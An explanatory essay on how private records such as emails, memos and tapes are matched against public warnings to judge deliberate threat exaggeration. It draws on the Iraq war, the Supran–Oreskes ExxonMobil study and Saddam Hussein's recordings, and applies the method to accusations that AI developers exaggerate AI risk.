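# Private versus public statements as evidence of deliberate threat exaggeration

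## What can private documents show about a public warning?

People who warn the public of a danger usually talk or write about it in private too, in meetings, emails and diaries. When those private words come out, historians, journalists, courts and official inquiries can compare them with the public warning to assess whether the speaker believed it. Scholars of war have done this with governments that wanted to attack a foreign enemy. The same method is relevant to a current dispute about artificial intelligence (AI), in which leading developers warn that their own technology could end human life and critics accuse them of spreading fear for gain.

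Suppose a county engineer tells a television reporter that the old dam above the town will certainly fail in the next big storm. That evening she emails a colleague that she would put the chance at about one in five. If a newspaper later prints the email, it will have revealed a mismatch, which is a difference between what one speaker says in private and in public about the same claim at about the same time. The email is fairly strong evidence that she misled the town, but hardly any evidence that the dam is safe. A one-in-five chance of failure is a serious danger, and the email is evidence of her opinion rather than of the dam's condition.

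### Accuracy and belief

Whether a warning is accurate and whether the speaker believed it are separate questions. If the storm comes and the dam bursts, the engineer was right, but she still claimed a certainty she did not have. If she had been certain and the dam had stood for another fifty years, she would have made a sincere error, meaning a wrong public claim that the speaker believed. In *Why Leaders Lie*, the political scientist John Mearsheimer also separates the two, noting that a person who thinks he is lying may have his facts wrong and tell the truth by accident. He describes his own concern as "truthfulness, not the truth."

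The two questions are related. The engineer has inspected the dam and the reporter has not, so the engineer's private doubt gives an outsider evidence about the dam as well as about her. The strength of that evidence depends on how good she is at judging dams.

With accuracy set aside, speakers differ in how alarmed they are in private and how alarmed they sound in public. That gives four combinations.

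| | Low public alarm | High public alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **High private alarm** | Understatement | Candour |
| **Low private alarm** | Shared calm | Deliberate exaggeration |

Only the bottom right cell is deliberate exaggeration, which means publicly describing a danger as greater or more certain than the speaker believes it to be. Understatement is the reverse, as when an engineer tells a town that its dam is sound but privately tells her sister to move uphill. Public and private statements differ in both cells, so a difference is evidence of exaggeration only if the public statement is the more alarming one. In the other two cells the statements match, but the speakers can still be badly wrong about the danger.

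The table is coarse. The engineer who privately puts the chance at one in five falls somewhere between candour and exaggeration, because she is alarmed in both settings but more certain in public. A speaker cannot be placed in the table until someone finds a private remark they made about the danger, since the absence of such remarks does not show that the speaker was privately calm.

### Threat inflation, lying, spin and concealment

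Scholars of security policy use the term threat inflation for the presentation of a danger as greater than the available evidence supports, whether knowingly or not. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, gives the most exact account. He was writing about the campaign by President George W. Bush's administration to win support for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and he lists four signs, any one of which is enough:

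1. claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would accept as plausible;
2. a steady run of worst-case claims on factual matters that have little logical connection with each other;
3. a double standard in weighing intelligence, so that the worst-case reading gets the easier test;
4. circular reasoning, as when officials inferred Iraq's weapons from Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions and his intentions from the weapons.

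Kaufmann finds that the administration's case for war meets all four criteria. An investigator can apply them using only the speeches and the available evidence, without knowing what any official privately thought, and an official who sincerely believed the warnings could meet every one.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, writes in one chapter that threat inflation "need not involve lying." Its example is a person who warns skiers on the gentle slopes of New Hampshire about avalanches and tells them true stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies, but leaves out how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire. Cato also concedes that a prudent warning can be hard to tell from an inflated one, especially when the speaker's job is to warn.

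A private record may show that a speaker held information, or a level of doubt, that the public warning left out. It is one of the few kinds of evidence that could separate deliberate exaggeration from sincere error, and researchers disagree about how often threat inflation is deliberate. Cavanaugh (2007), in *From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD*, studied three American cases: early estimates of the Soviet threat, the escalation in Vietnam and the Iraq war. Jane Cramer examined four national panics between 1950 and 2003 and concluded that political players had orchestrated all of them, according to the University of Oregon's page *Dr. Jane K. Cramer*. Much of the academic literature instead blames honest misperception, such as psychological bias or poor intelligence. The Cato Institute chapter argues that scholars of international relations overuse this explanation and neglect dishonesty,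 probably because politicians hide it, and that leaders who mislead on purpose are the main cause of national errors about threats. Yet the same chapter allows that new leaders repeat inflated claims "either because doing so seems politically safe or because they believe it," and their public statements sound the same in both cases.

How a speaker used that information also matters. Mearsheimer divides deception into lying, spinning and concealment. Lying is saying something one knows or suspects is false in the hope that others will believe it, or arranging true facts to imply something one knows is untrue. Spinning is stressing the convenient facts and playing down the rest. Concealment is withholding facts that would weaken one's position. In his example of concealment, two captured al-Qaeda figures separately told American interrogators that Osama bin Laden had considered asking Saddam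 Hussein for an alliance but decided against it. The administration did not tell the public this while it was claiming that bin Laden and Saddam worked together.

The engineer's "certainly" is a lie under this scheme, though a small one. The first of the four major lies Mearsheimer attributes to the Bush administration is of the same kind. Key figures claimed to be completely certain that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when they were not. Spin is harder to classify. An official who describes only the worst case may assert nothing false, but if he privately thinks that case is remote, he leaves his audience more frightened than he is. To prove this, an investigator needs a record of what the official knew and chose to omit, which a stray remark expressing doubt seldom provides.

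A leader can deliberately exaggerate a real threat, and can do so for unselfish reasons. Mearsheimer's book is largely about leaders who lied for what they believed was the good of their country. In 1941 Franklin Roosevelt lied about a German attack on the destroyer USS *Greer* because he wanted the United States in the war against Nazi Germany. Mearsheimer thinks the danger was real and the lie justified.

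### Private records and how they become public

A private record is anything said or written for a restricted audience. This includes emails, chat messages, meeting minutes, diaries, intelligence assessments, confidential filings, and spoken remarks that a listener later repeats. These records become public in a few ways, and in each case someone chooses what to disclose.

Private documents become public fastest through leaks, when a person with access passes them to a reporter. The Downing Street memo, the minutes of a British government meeting on Iraq in July 2002, came out this way. Governments also declassify secret papers, often with parts blacked out. Kaufmann relies on an American intelligence estimate from October 2002, in which analysts concluded that Saddam Hussein was unlikely to start an unprovoked attack with weapons of mass destruction. The estimate shows what analysts had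 told the government, but it does not by itself show what the president thought of their advice.

Lawsuits are a third way to learn what was said privately. In discovery, before the trial, each side can force the other to hand over documents, and lawyers can question witnesses under oath in depositions. Private companies seldom release their internal discussions by choice, so outsiders depend heavily on litigation to see them.

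Official inquiries can gather documents and testimony on a scale that no journalist can match, but their conclusions need checking against that evidence. The Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, concluded in 2004 that Saddam's public posture had been a bluff, meant to deter Iran by suggesting that he had banned weapons. Mearsheimer found no proof of a bluff in the group's report. He did find its statement that Saddam "never discussed using deception as a policy," and supporting testimony from a trusted deputy.

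Memoirs and insider accounts appear last, usually after the speaker or a colleague has left office. Kaufmann uses several, including a book about former Treasury Secretary Paul O'Neill and another by the former counterterrorism official Richard Clarke, as evidence that Bush's circle had wanted to remove Saddam since early 2001. Memoirists write with hindsight and a reputation to protect. George Tenet, who ran the Central Intelligence Agency before the war, repeated the story of Saddam's bluff in his memoir, where it helps to excuse his agency's mistake.

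### The accusation about AI

Critics now direct the charge of exaggeration mostly at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also called for slower development. The charge became a subject of national debate in September 2026, when Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think it may wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

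Several critics think that public warnings about AI are a sales pitch, or work like one. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told a Goldman Sachs conference that the industry was about to launch cybersecurity products. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, quotes him: "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*, reported that in July a security expert had called Anthropic's warnings about its own models "pure hype." The media scholar Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues more carefully that talk of doom helps to sell AI, "intentional or not," because a technology that could wipe out civilisation must be powerful enough to answer email. He allows that the risk may also be real, so his argument could hold even if the warnings are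 completely sincere.

Other critics allege that the companies want to shape the law. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, posted that Anthropic was pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He meant that Anthropic was using fear to obtain strict rules that only it could easily meet, which would shut out start-ups and freely available models. He was answering an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). A year later the columnist Tiana Lowe Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued that the company depends on AI remaining an "effective oligopoly." Huang alleges nearly the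 opposite, saying in the CBS interview that the companies wanted relief from existing laws (Hong, 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*).

President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax and part of a "sick conspiracy," and Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). Critics outside Trump's camp and outside the United States have made similar accusations. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes a Democratic donor with money in an AI company who dismissed the safety claims in cruder terms, and *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) includes the Chinese authorities among those who see fearmongering.

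The accused reject these charges. Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*), and Amodei published a long rebuttal that month. The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys," though Fortune (2025) reports him saying that his firm has a stake in it. Amodei answered the capture charge in more detail in August 2026. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, he said that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has backed exempt firms below a certain revenue or level of spending on training. If that description is right, it weakens the capture charge but has no bearing on whether Amodei believes his warnings.

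In the press reports of their remarks, Huang, Trump and Sacks cite no email, minute or private conversation in which anyone at an AI company admits to doubting the danger. They argue from motive instead. Huang said that the warnings made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons," but added, "I don't know what their motives are." Someone with a motive to frighten people may also be frightened, and the same reasoning would count against Huang, who sells more chips if governments leave AI alone. Erik Gordon, a business professor whom Bomey interviewed, agreed that Huang was "talking his own book" but still thought his optimism was genuine, whereas Amodei's critics rarely accept that he could be both self-interested and sincere.

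Two episodes come closer to private evidence. The first started the August exchange, when the investor Gavin Baker said on Sacks's podcast that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei had predicted that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point." Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense." Baker's account is second-hand, and the alleged prediction is about market dominance. If Amodei did make it, it would show that he had enormous faith in the power of AI, which fits a sincere fear of AI at least as well as a feigned one.

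The second is a leaked memo, obtained by Curi and Caputo, that circulated in the White House in September 2026. Its author, an outside political adviser to Trump, blames effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with ties to AI safety research, for building an "AI-doom pipeline," and names Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network. Amodei denies being a member. As Curi and Caputo describe it, the memo attacks his associations and ideology but offers no sign that he privately doubts what he says. Its criticism of his ideology is hard to reconcile with the charge of bad faith, because someone committed to a doomsday ideology would presumably believe its predictions.

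Better material for testing the charge of deliberate exaggeration includes emails about the dangers of AI that OpenAI's founders sent one another years before a lawsuit made them public.

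## How is a private statement matched with a public one?

A private email is evidence of exaggeration only if there is a public statement to compare it with, and a poorly chosen pair can appear to conflict when it doesn't. Researchers have no standard manual for making the comparison. In *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences*, the political scientists George and Bennett write that they had found no book or major article that dealt adequately with how to weigh archival documents. Historians and communication researchers have nevertheless worked out most of the steps. The fullest attempt to quantify a mismatch is a study of the oil company ExxonMobil.

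### Choosing the pair

The investigator starts by writing down the exact claim. "The dam is dangerous" could mean that it will fail in the next storm or that a failure would reach the town. An engineer who publicly predicts a failure and privately doubts that the water would reach the town has not contradicted herself.

Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, quote an internal Exxon briefing from 1982. Its authors saw "no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming," but they estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 1.3 to 3.1 degrees Celsius. They expected warming but thought nobody could detect it yet, so either side could quote the briefing if the claim were framed as loosely as "global warming is real."

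The investigator then looks for private statements by the person who made the public claim. A colleague's statements are weaker evidence. If another engineer in the same office writes that the dam is sound, the two may sincerely disagree. Any large organisation is likely to employ someone who doubts the official line, so finding one such person reveals little about what the spokesman thinks. Honest disagreement is a much less likely explanation when the same person says one thing in public and the opposite in private.

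A colleague's doubts matter more if they reached the speaker. George and Bennett pass on some checks from the political scientist Deborah Larson, which cover who initialled the memo, whether it has comments in the margin, and whether its paragraphs reappear in later papers from higher up. An official may still have initialled a memo without reading it, or read it without agreeing. George and Bennett also ask which phrases in a public speech are the official's own and which a speechwriter supplied. This matters a good deal when the whole case rests on one word such as "certainly."

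The two statements' dates need to be close because people change their minds. If the engineer puts the risk at one in five on Monday, inspects the dam on Wednesday and tells a reporter on Friday that it will fail, she may have been candid throughout. The acceptable gap depends on how fast the evidence was changing. George and Bennett recommend reading the newspapers of the period alongside the secret files, since officials were often reacting to the news or trying to influence it.

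### Reading each text in context

George and Bennett's main rule for archival work is to ask "who is speaking to whom, for what purpose and under what circumstances." Alexander George first developed it in a study of Nazi propaganda, where analysts had tried to infer the leaders' intentions from their broadcasts. Researchers who follow the rule also read a secret memo as an attempt to influence its reader. The writer may want a bigger budget, or protection from blame if things go wrong.

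George and Bennett use the example of Lyndon Johnson's decision in July 1965 to send large numbers of ground troops to Vietnam. Some archival papers suggest that Johnson carefully sought out every point of view, but the political scientist Larry Berman concluded that he had already decided, and consulted his advisers to build support and make the decision look legitimate. If Berman is right, a researcher who relied only on what people said at those meetings would wrongly conclude that Johnson was still deciding. Officials also write for posterity. One scholar who spent a year in a national security office told George and Bennett that staff sometimes deliberately distorted the classified record of important decisions. An investigator should at least note each document's audience, purpose and genre, and who released it and why, before drawing conclusions from it.

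Reading the passage around a quotation also helps. In an internal study from 1979, Exxon staff wrote that the present trend of fossil fuel use "will cause dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050." The line comes from a list that begins "The most widely held theory is that," and they went on to warn of "great uncertainty" in the climate models. They were reporting a theory that they took seriously, rather than making a flat prediction for the company. This is still damaging to a company that later told the public the science was unsettled, but less damaging than the quotation appears on its own.

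### Coding and counting

An investigator comparing one pair of statements can argue about what each one means, but for a hundred documents the usual method is content coding, in which readers assign each text to a category under written rules. The categories should capture both what the writer asserts and how confidently. A second reader then codes a sample independently to test whether different readers applying the rules choose the same categories.

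Researchers comparing private and public statements need to count agreements as well as contradictions. Someone who searches a large archive only for contradictions will usually find a few, but can't judge how common they are without knowing how many statements matched. Ackerman (2021), in *From Words to War*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Chicago, compared presidents' public speeches about terrorism with declassified papers from the Reagan through George W. Bush administrations. To limit cherry-picking, Ackerman chose the episode from each presidency that appeared most often in an independent archive's collection. The public and private statements rarely contradicted each other.

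This is a small study by one reader, working from papers that the government had agreed to release. It is useful mainly because Ackerman found, instead of contradictions, that officials used their private discussions to plan how the president would present an attack. Ackerman concluded that the resulting speeches did inflate the threat. A memo about how to win public support for a policy will match the speech based on it, so a coder could record the pair as an agreement. But the memo shows what effect the officials wanted, and may contain nothing about how large they thought the danger was. Coders need a separate category for such documents.

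### The ExxonMobil study

The ExxonMobil case concerns understatement rather than exaggeration. In 2015, journalists reported that Exxon's own scientists had understood climate change decades earlier. The company accused the journalists of cherry-picking and published a set of documents, inviting people to read them all and make up their own minds. Supran and Oreskes, then both at Harvard, accepted the invitation.

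They gathered 187 documents from 1977 to 2014: 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed papers, 47 publications without peer review (such as speeches, pamphlets and conference papers), and 36 "advertorials." The advertorials were paid advertisements in *The New York Times*, written in the style of opinion columns.

They coded each document on whether climate change is real and caused by humans, whether it is serious, and whether it can be solved. On the first question, they marked each relevant passage as accepting human-caused warming, doubting it or taking no position. Acceptance could be explicit, with or without numbers, or implied, as when a researcher took for granted that greenhouse gases cause warming. They then gave each document an overall label, using a mixed category for those that contained both acceptance and doubt.

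One of the two authors coded everything, and both independently coded a random sample of 36 documents. They agreed on 93 percent of individual passages. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.84.

Supran and Oreskes excused some of the company's early doubts because scientists had reasonable doubts at the time. In documents up to 1990, they excused doubt that the planet was warming, and in documents up to 1995, they excused doubt that humans were the cause. The cutoffs are the years in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, first reached each conclusion.

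| Type of document | Total | Taking a position | Accepting | Doubting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) | 1 (2%) |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) | at most 1 (5%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) | 6 (17%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) | 21 (81%) |

The remaining documents were mixed, or contained only doubts that the authors considered reasonable for the date.

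The figure of 80 percent for internal documents depends heavily on the filter. Without it, only 17 percent of them plainly accept human-caused warming, 61 percent are mixed and 22 percent express doubt alone. The filter makes sense if the question is whether the company departed from the science of the day. It is less suitable for a study of what Exxon's staff believed in 1982, which should also count their reasonable doubts. The contrast with the advertisements remains even without the filter, since 78 percent of the internal documents accept human-caused warming at least in part, against 19 percent of the advertorials.

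Supran and Oreskes conclude that the advertisements gave the public only the doubting side of a mixed internal discussion. In Mearsheimer's terms, this is mostly spinning. A few advertisements went further, including one from 2000 that used a reconstruction of Sargasso Sea temperatures to suggest that recent warming might be natural. The scientist who produced the data called this use "very misleading."

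The study is clear about the claim and counts agreements, but it is weaker on dates. Only 4 of the 20 internal documents that take a position come from 1989 to 2004, when the advertisements ran. However, the evidence for human-caused warming grew stronger in those years. Honest changes of mind should therefore have led the advertisements to express less doubt than the older memos, but they expressed more.

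It is also hard to identify the speaker. The closest matches in time come from the peer-reviewed papers. In 2004 an ExxonMobil scientist published work that took the warming effect of carbon dioxide for granted, while an advertisement that year stressed how little anyone could establish about the human role. But those papers were public, if little read, and one scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, co-authored 52 of the 72 in the study. They are good evidence of what Kheshgi and his colleagues thought, but weaker evidence of what the people who approved the advertisements thought.

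Other documents help connect the scientists with the management. In 1978 the Exxon scientist James Black showed the company's management committee a graph of the warming expected if carbon dioxide doubled by 2050. By 1988–89 an internal communications plan aimed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science of the greenhouse effect. The plan is close to the evidence needed to show spin, because it shows staff choosing in advance which part of the truth to stress. Neither document proves that a particular executive disbelieved the advertisements. Lee Raymond, ExxonMobil's chief executive, said in a 2002 speech that the company did not believe science had demonstrated the link between fossil fuels and warming. Testing his sincerity would require his private statements from around that time, but nearly all of the study's internal documents are more than a decade older.

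Exxon's scientists were good judges of the subject. Supran later told the Senate Budget Committee that 63 to 83 percent of the company's projections, depending on the measure, had accurately forecast the warming that followed.

### The company's objections

ExxonMobil hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a professor of communication at Cleveland State University who wrote a textbook on content analysis, to review the study. The company filed her report in a Texas court in March 2018. She disclosed the payment at the start, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*. She concluded that the study had seven fundamental flaws and did not show that there was a discrepancy or that the company had misled anyone.

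She objected first to the coders. Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change* quotes her view that coders should not know the research question, and that these coders "were as non-blind as could be imagined." They were the investigators themselves, and one of them had already said on Twitter in 2015 that Exxon had deliberately misled the public. The high agreement between the two coders does not rule out bias, because two people with the same opinion can make the same mistake.

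A better defence is that Supran and Oreskes published the quotations behind their coding of every document, so that anyone could check the coding. In their *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020), they point out that the company had not challenged their findings on any of the 187 documents. In *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2021), they used software to compare the vocabulary and topics of 180 documents, and found that the company had publicly overemphasised some terms and avoided others. This method is less open to a coder's bias, but it can detect only differences in language, which people still have to interpret.

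According to InsideSources, Neuendorf also complained that the coders had skimmed some documents and used outside knowledge of their context. Her standards conflict here with George and Bennett's. Content analysts want coders to rely on the words alone, so that any trained reader would get the same result, while historians think the words alone are often misleading. One compromise is to have blind coders classify the assertions and specialists then record the audience and purpose separately. Blinding would only partly work here, since most readers can tell an advertisement from a technical memo.

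She also objected that content analysis cannot show how the public reacted. That is true, and "misled" is an awkward word for a study with no data on readers, but the objection does not affect the comparison of the texts. She noted that the documents were neither a complete set nor a random sample, a problem that affects any study of disclosed papers.

The most important objection for a study of sincerity is that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999. The advertorials from before the merger were Mobil's, and 9 of the 21 doubtful ones ran in 1997 alone, but almost all the internal documents were Exxon's. The study therefore partly compares one company's files with another company's advertising, which is the problem of the two engineers on a larger scale. The separation also weakens the link between Exxon's communications plan and the advertisements that followed it. ExxonMobil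 vice-president Vijay Swarup raised this objection in a published comment in 2020, and added that the study covered less than 3 percent of the available advertorials.

Supran and Oreskes replied that most of the company's advertorials had nothing to do with climate. In an addendum published the same year, they searched 1,448 advertisements and found more that took a position on human-caused warming. With these included, the share expressing doubt from 1989 to 2004 was 72 percent rather than 81 percent. From 1972 to 2009 it was 51 percent, partly because later advertisements tended to accept climate change implicitly.

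The researchers then examined the merged company separately and found that ExxonMobil's own advertorials from 2000 to 2004 expressed doubt in 12 of the 16 that took a position. They had also found a 1983 status report in which Mobil staff noted "considerable scientific uncertainty" but warned that doubling carbon dioxide could raise average temperatures by 3 to 6 degrees Fahrenheit and might lead to the flooding of coastal cities. The report shows that people at Mobil knew of the danger, although it predates the 1997 advertisements by fourteen years. The researchers also argue that ExxonMobil inherited responsibility for both companies, but that argument concerns liability and is not evidence of what anyone believed.

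Each side also attacked the other's funding. ExxonMobil complained that the Rockefeller Family Fund had helped pay for the study, and Supran and Oreskes called Neuendorf's report, which had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, part of a "product defense strategy." Funding is a good reason to check the coding, but it does not show that any of it is wrong.

### Adapting the design to exaggeration

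To study exaggeration, coders would need a scale with several degrees of probability and severity, and a place to record when the speaker expected the harm. Reversing the direction of the ExxonMobil scheme's categories would not be enough, because its most alarmed category is simple acceptance. A scientist who expected slight warming and an advertiser who predicted the end of civilisation would both fall into it. Under such a scheme, the engineer's "one in five" and her "certainly" would both count as accepting that the dam might fail, so the coders would miss her exaggeration.

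A study of deliberate exaggeration would also have to drop the filter. Reversed to apply to alarms, the filter would excuse any alarm that experts shared at the time. That would be reasonable in a study of threat inflation, but a speaker who repeats the experts' warning while privately rejecting it is still exaggerating deliberately.

Genre is a harder problem, because technical staff fill their memos with caveats and speechwriters cut them for length and clarity. This alone can make public warnings look more confident than private ones, even when everyone is sincere. Supran and Oreskes found the opposite pattern, with more uncertainty in short public advertisements than in technical papers, so genre makes their result more convincing. In a study of exaggeration, it would produce false positives. One safeguard is to compare how the same speaker talks in public and in private about subjects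 on which they have nothing to gain from fear. If the caveats disappear there too, their absence from a warning is little evidence of deliberate exaggeration.

ExxonMobil's papers could be used to test for exaggeration, because the company's advertisements were alarming about the cost of climate policy. They described the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to cut emissions, as "financially crippling" and "economy-wrecking." At least one private document, the 1982 briefing, also warned of a "severe impact" on the world's economies if countries cut their energy use too soon. Supran and Oreskes recorded whether each document cast doubt on solutions, but not how large a cost it predicted, so their results cannot show whether the company exaggerated the cost.

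In 2018 ExxonMobil accused its opponents of exaggeration. One of them, San Mateo County in California, had sued it and other energy companies the year before, claiming a 93 percent chance of a "devastating" flood before 2050. But Legal Newsline reports that in bond offerings in 2014 and 2016, the county had told investors it was "unable to predict" whether sea-level rise or flooding from a major storm would occur. The claims overlap and the dates are fairly close. However, the private lawyers who filed the suit were working for a share of any winnings, which gave them a strong reason to stress the harm, and the sentence in the bond documents reads like a general disclaimer. Both texts were also written for outsiders, so an investigator would need the flood estimates that county officials sent one another to find out whether the county believed its own figure.

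## Are people more sincere in private?

The engineer's email counts against her only if she was more honest with her colleague than with the reporter. Every attempt to use private records to show that a warning was insincere depends on the same assumption.

At one extreme described by psychologists, people express the same beliefs to everyone. At the other, called impression management, they shape each remark to impress whoever is listening. Private records would add nothing to public speeches if everyone were at the first extreme, and would be no more reliable than the speeches if everyone were at the second. Comparing the records with the speeches therefore works only if people manage impressions less in private than in public.

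### The case for private candour

A public warning is usually meant to persuade people, while many private remarks are meant to help someone decide what to do. For example, if an engineer gives her colleagues a false figure, they may order the wrong repair.

It is also safer to admit doubt in private. If a minister tells parliament that he is sixty percent sure of a threat, his opponents can use it against him, but he can tell an aide the same thing with little risk. According to Bocconi University's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, Luca Braghieri found that concern about social image makes people's public political statements up to 50 percent less informative, because they censor themselves to conform.

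Leaders sometimes seek privacy for this reason. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) quotes a letter that President John F. Kennedy wrote to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in October 1961, during their confrontation over Berlin. Kennedy insisted that they keep their correspondence wholly secret, so that it could be "free from the polemics of the 'cold war' debate."

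The political scientist James Scott developed a broader version of the idea in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). He uses "public transcript" for what the powerful and the powerless say openly to each other, and "hidden transcript" for what each group says out of the other's hearing. One of his examples is Aggy, an enslaved cook in the American South who was quiet and deferential in front of her master. After he beat her daughter, she waited until he had left the kitchen and then told a white governess, whom she trusted, about the vengeance she expected to see one day. Anyone who had heard only what Aggy said to her master would have misjudged her. Scott thought that the powerful use their own hidden transcript to discuss aims and methods that they can't openly admit.

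### Private audiences

Scott did not treat the hidden transcript as simply the truth. People produce it for a different audience and under different pressures, which can also distort what they say. A worker who likes the boss, for example, may have to hide it from coworkers in the canteen.

Superiors are the most obvious private audience. Latham's *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting* models how intelligence analysts who worry about their careers could tilt their reports towards what the president already believes. Even a top secret report could therefore be insincere, overstating a danger for an alarmed president or playing it down for a relaxed one.

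People may also tailor what they say in private to please donors. Barack Obama once said of some voters that "they cling to guns or religion," and Hillary Clinton put half of Donald Trump's supporters in a "basket of deplorables." Levine, in *on gaffes as evidence of sincere beliefs*, notes that these remarks are widely taken as the politicians' real opinions. But both politicians were speaking at fundraisers, to people whose money they wanted and who probably enjoyed the remarks. The same caution applies to the emails about the dangers of AI that Sam Altman sent to Elon Musk, who became a major early donor to OpenAI.

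Colleagues can have a similar effect even when they control neither money nor promotions. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran describes how social pressure leads people to misrepresent what they want, which he calls preference falsification. He also describes people misrepresenting what they believe, which is closer to the problem here. In his account, people deciding whether to speak honestly weigh the effect on the outcome, the effect on their reputation and the satisfaction of speaking their mind. One voice seldom changes the outcome, so the choice is usually between reputation and self-expression. Each person who stays silent makes dissent look rarer, which makes speaking up riskier for the next person. Kuran used this to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure until 1989 and then fell within months.

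Kuran calls a belief private when a person keeps it to themselves. An email to a colleague has an audience, so its writer can falsify beliefs in it much as in a speech. Suppose the engineer works in an office where everyone looks down on alarmists. She may be convinced that the dam will fail but write "one in five" to a colleague to protect her standing, and tell the reporter what she really thinks. An investigator would find the same mismatch as before and wrongly conclude that she exaggerated to the reporter.

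Investigators can also make the opposite error and mistake an insincere speaker for a sincere one. An employee of a charity founded to warn people about unsafe dams may stop believing the warnings but keep repeating them in internal meetings. Her private and public statements would match, so an investigator would record her as candid. Private agreement with a public warning is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity when the speaker would have lost her friends or her job by expressing doubt.

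### Saddam Hussein's tapes

Researchers can measure how much people's language changes in private, but few leaders have left enough private speech to study. Saddam Hussein was an exception. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces found about 2,300 tapes of meetings and telephone calls in which he took a leading part. He had wanted a record of what his ministers promised him. In January 1981, after a confusing series of calls with his generals, he ordered his staff to start recording all telephone calls. He did not expect outsiders to hear the tapes.

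The political scientists Stephen Dyson and Alexandra Raleigh compared about 58,000 words of these private transcripts with 330,000 words of Saddam's speeches and interviews on international affairs from 1977 to 2000. Their software counted certain kinds of words. It classified the verbs he used for other countries' actions as friendly or hostile, to measure how hostile he thought those countries were, and classified the verbs he used for his own side's actions the same way. It also estimated how much he thought he could control events. It measured what psychologists call conceptual complexity by comparing his use of tentative words, such as "approximately" and "possibility," with his use of definite ones, such as "absolutely" and "certainly."

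The table gives the scores, with the average for 110 world leaders. Lower scores in the first two rows mean more hostility.

| | Average leader | All topics, private | All topics, public | On the US, private | On the US, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View of others | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| View of own side | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.37 |
| Control over events | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
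| Complexity | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Across all topics, Saddam sounded much the same in public and in private. He saw a hostile world and favoured hostile methods in both, and he was slightly more confident of his influence in private. The main difference was his more tentative language in private. Dyson and Raleigh also scored his remarks on Iran and Israel separately. In thirteen of the resulting sixteen comparisons, his public and private scores fell on the same side of the world average. They concluded that a leader's public speech is a reasonable guide to private beliefs.

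The three widest of the sixteen gaps between Saddam's public and private statements, measured against the normal spread among leaders, all concern the United States. In public he made the United States sound more hostile, and Iraq more peaceful, than he did in private. A propagandist exaggerating a foreign threat would do the same. Dyson and Raleigh describe these as differences of degree, because he was hostile to the Americans in both settings. Their private sample on the United States is also only about 7,000 words, so a few unusual meetings could have skewed it.

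Dyson and Raleigh accept that Saddam may have been performing for his advisers too, and suggest that checking this would require diaries or similarly intimate papers. The speeches and transcripts also stop in 2000, so they can't be used to test the claim that he was bluffing about banned weapons before the invasion.

### Kennedy, Thatcher and Clinton

Elected leaders might have more reason than Saddam to say one thing and think another, because he never had to win a free election. Most comparisons of their public and private speech use operational code analysis, which also produced two of the measures applied to Saddam. Nathan Leites invented it after the Second World War to help the American government understand how the Bolsheviks negotiated. Alexander George, who had studied Nazi propaganda, later turned it into ten questions about a leader's beliefs, such as whether politics is basically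 harmony or conflict.

*The operational code approach to profiling political leaders* (Dyson and Parent, 2018) describes the modern version of operational code analysis, which uses software. The software finds each verb that describes one side acting on another, records who is acting, and scores the action from −3 for a punishment to +3 for a reward. When the Russian president Vladimir Putin said, "We are using force against the bandits, not the people," the statement scored −3 for his own side. A profile combines thousands of these scores.

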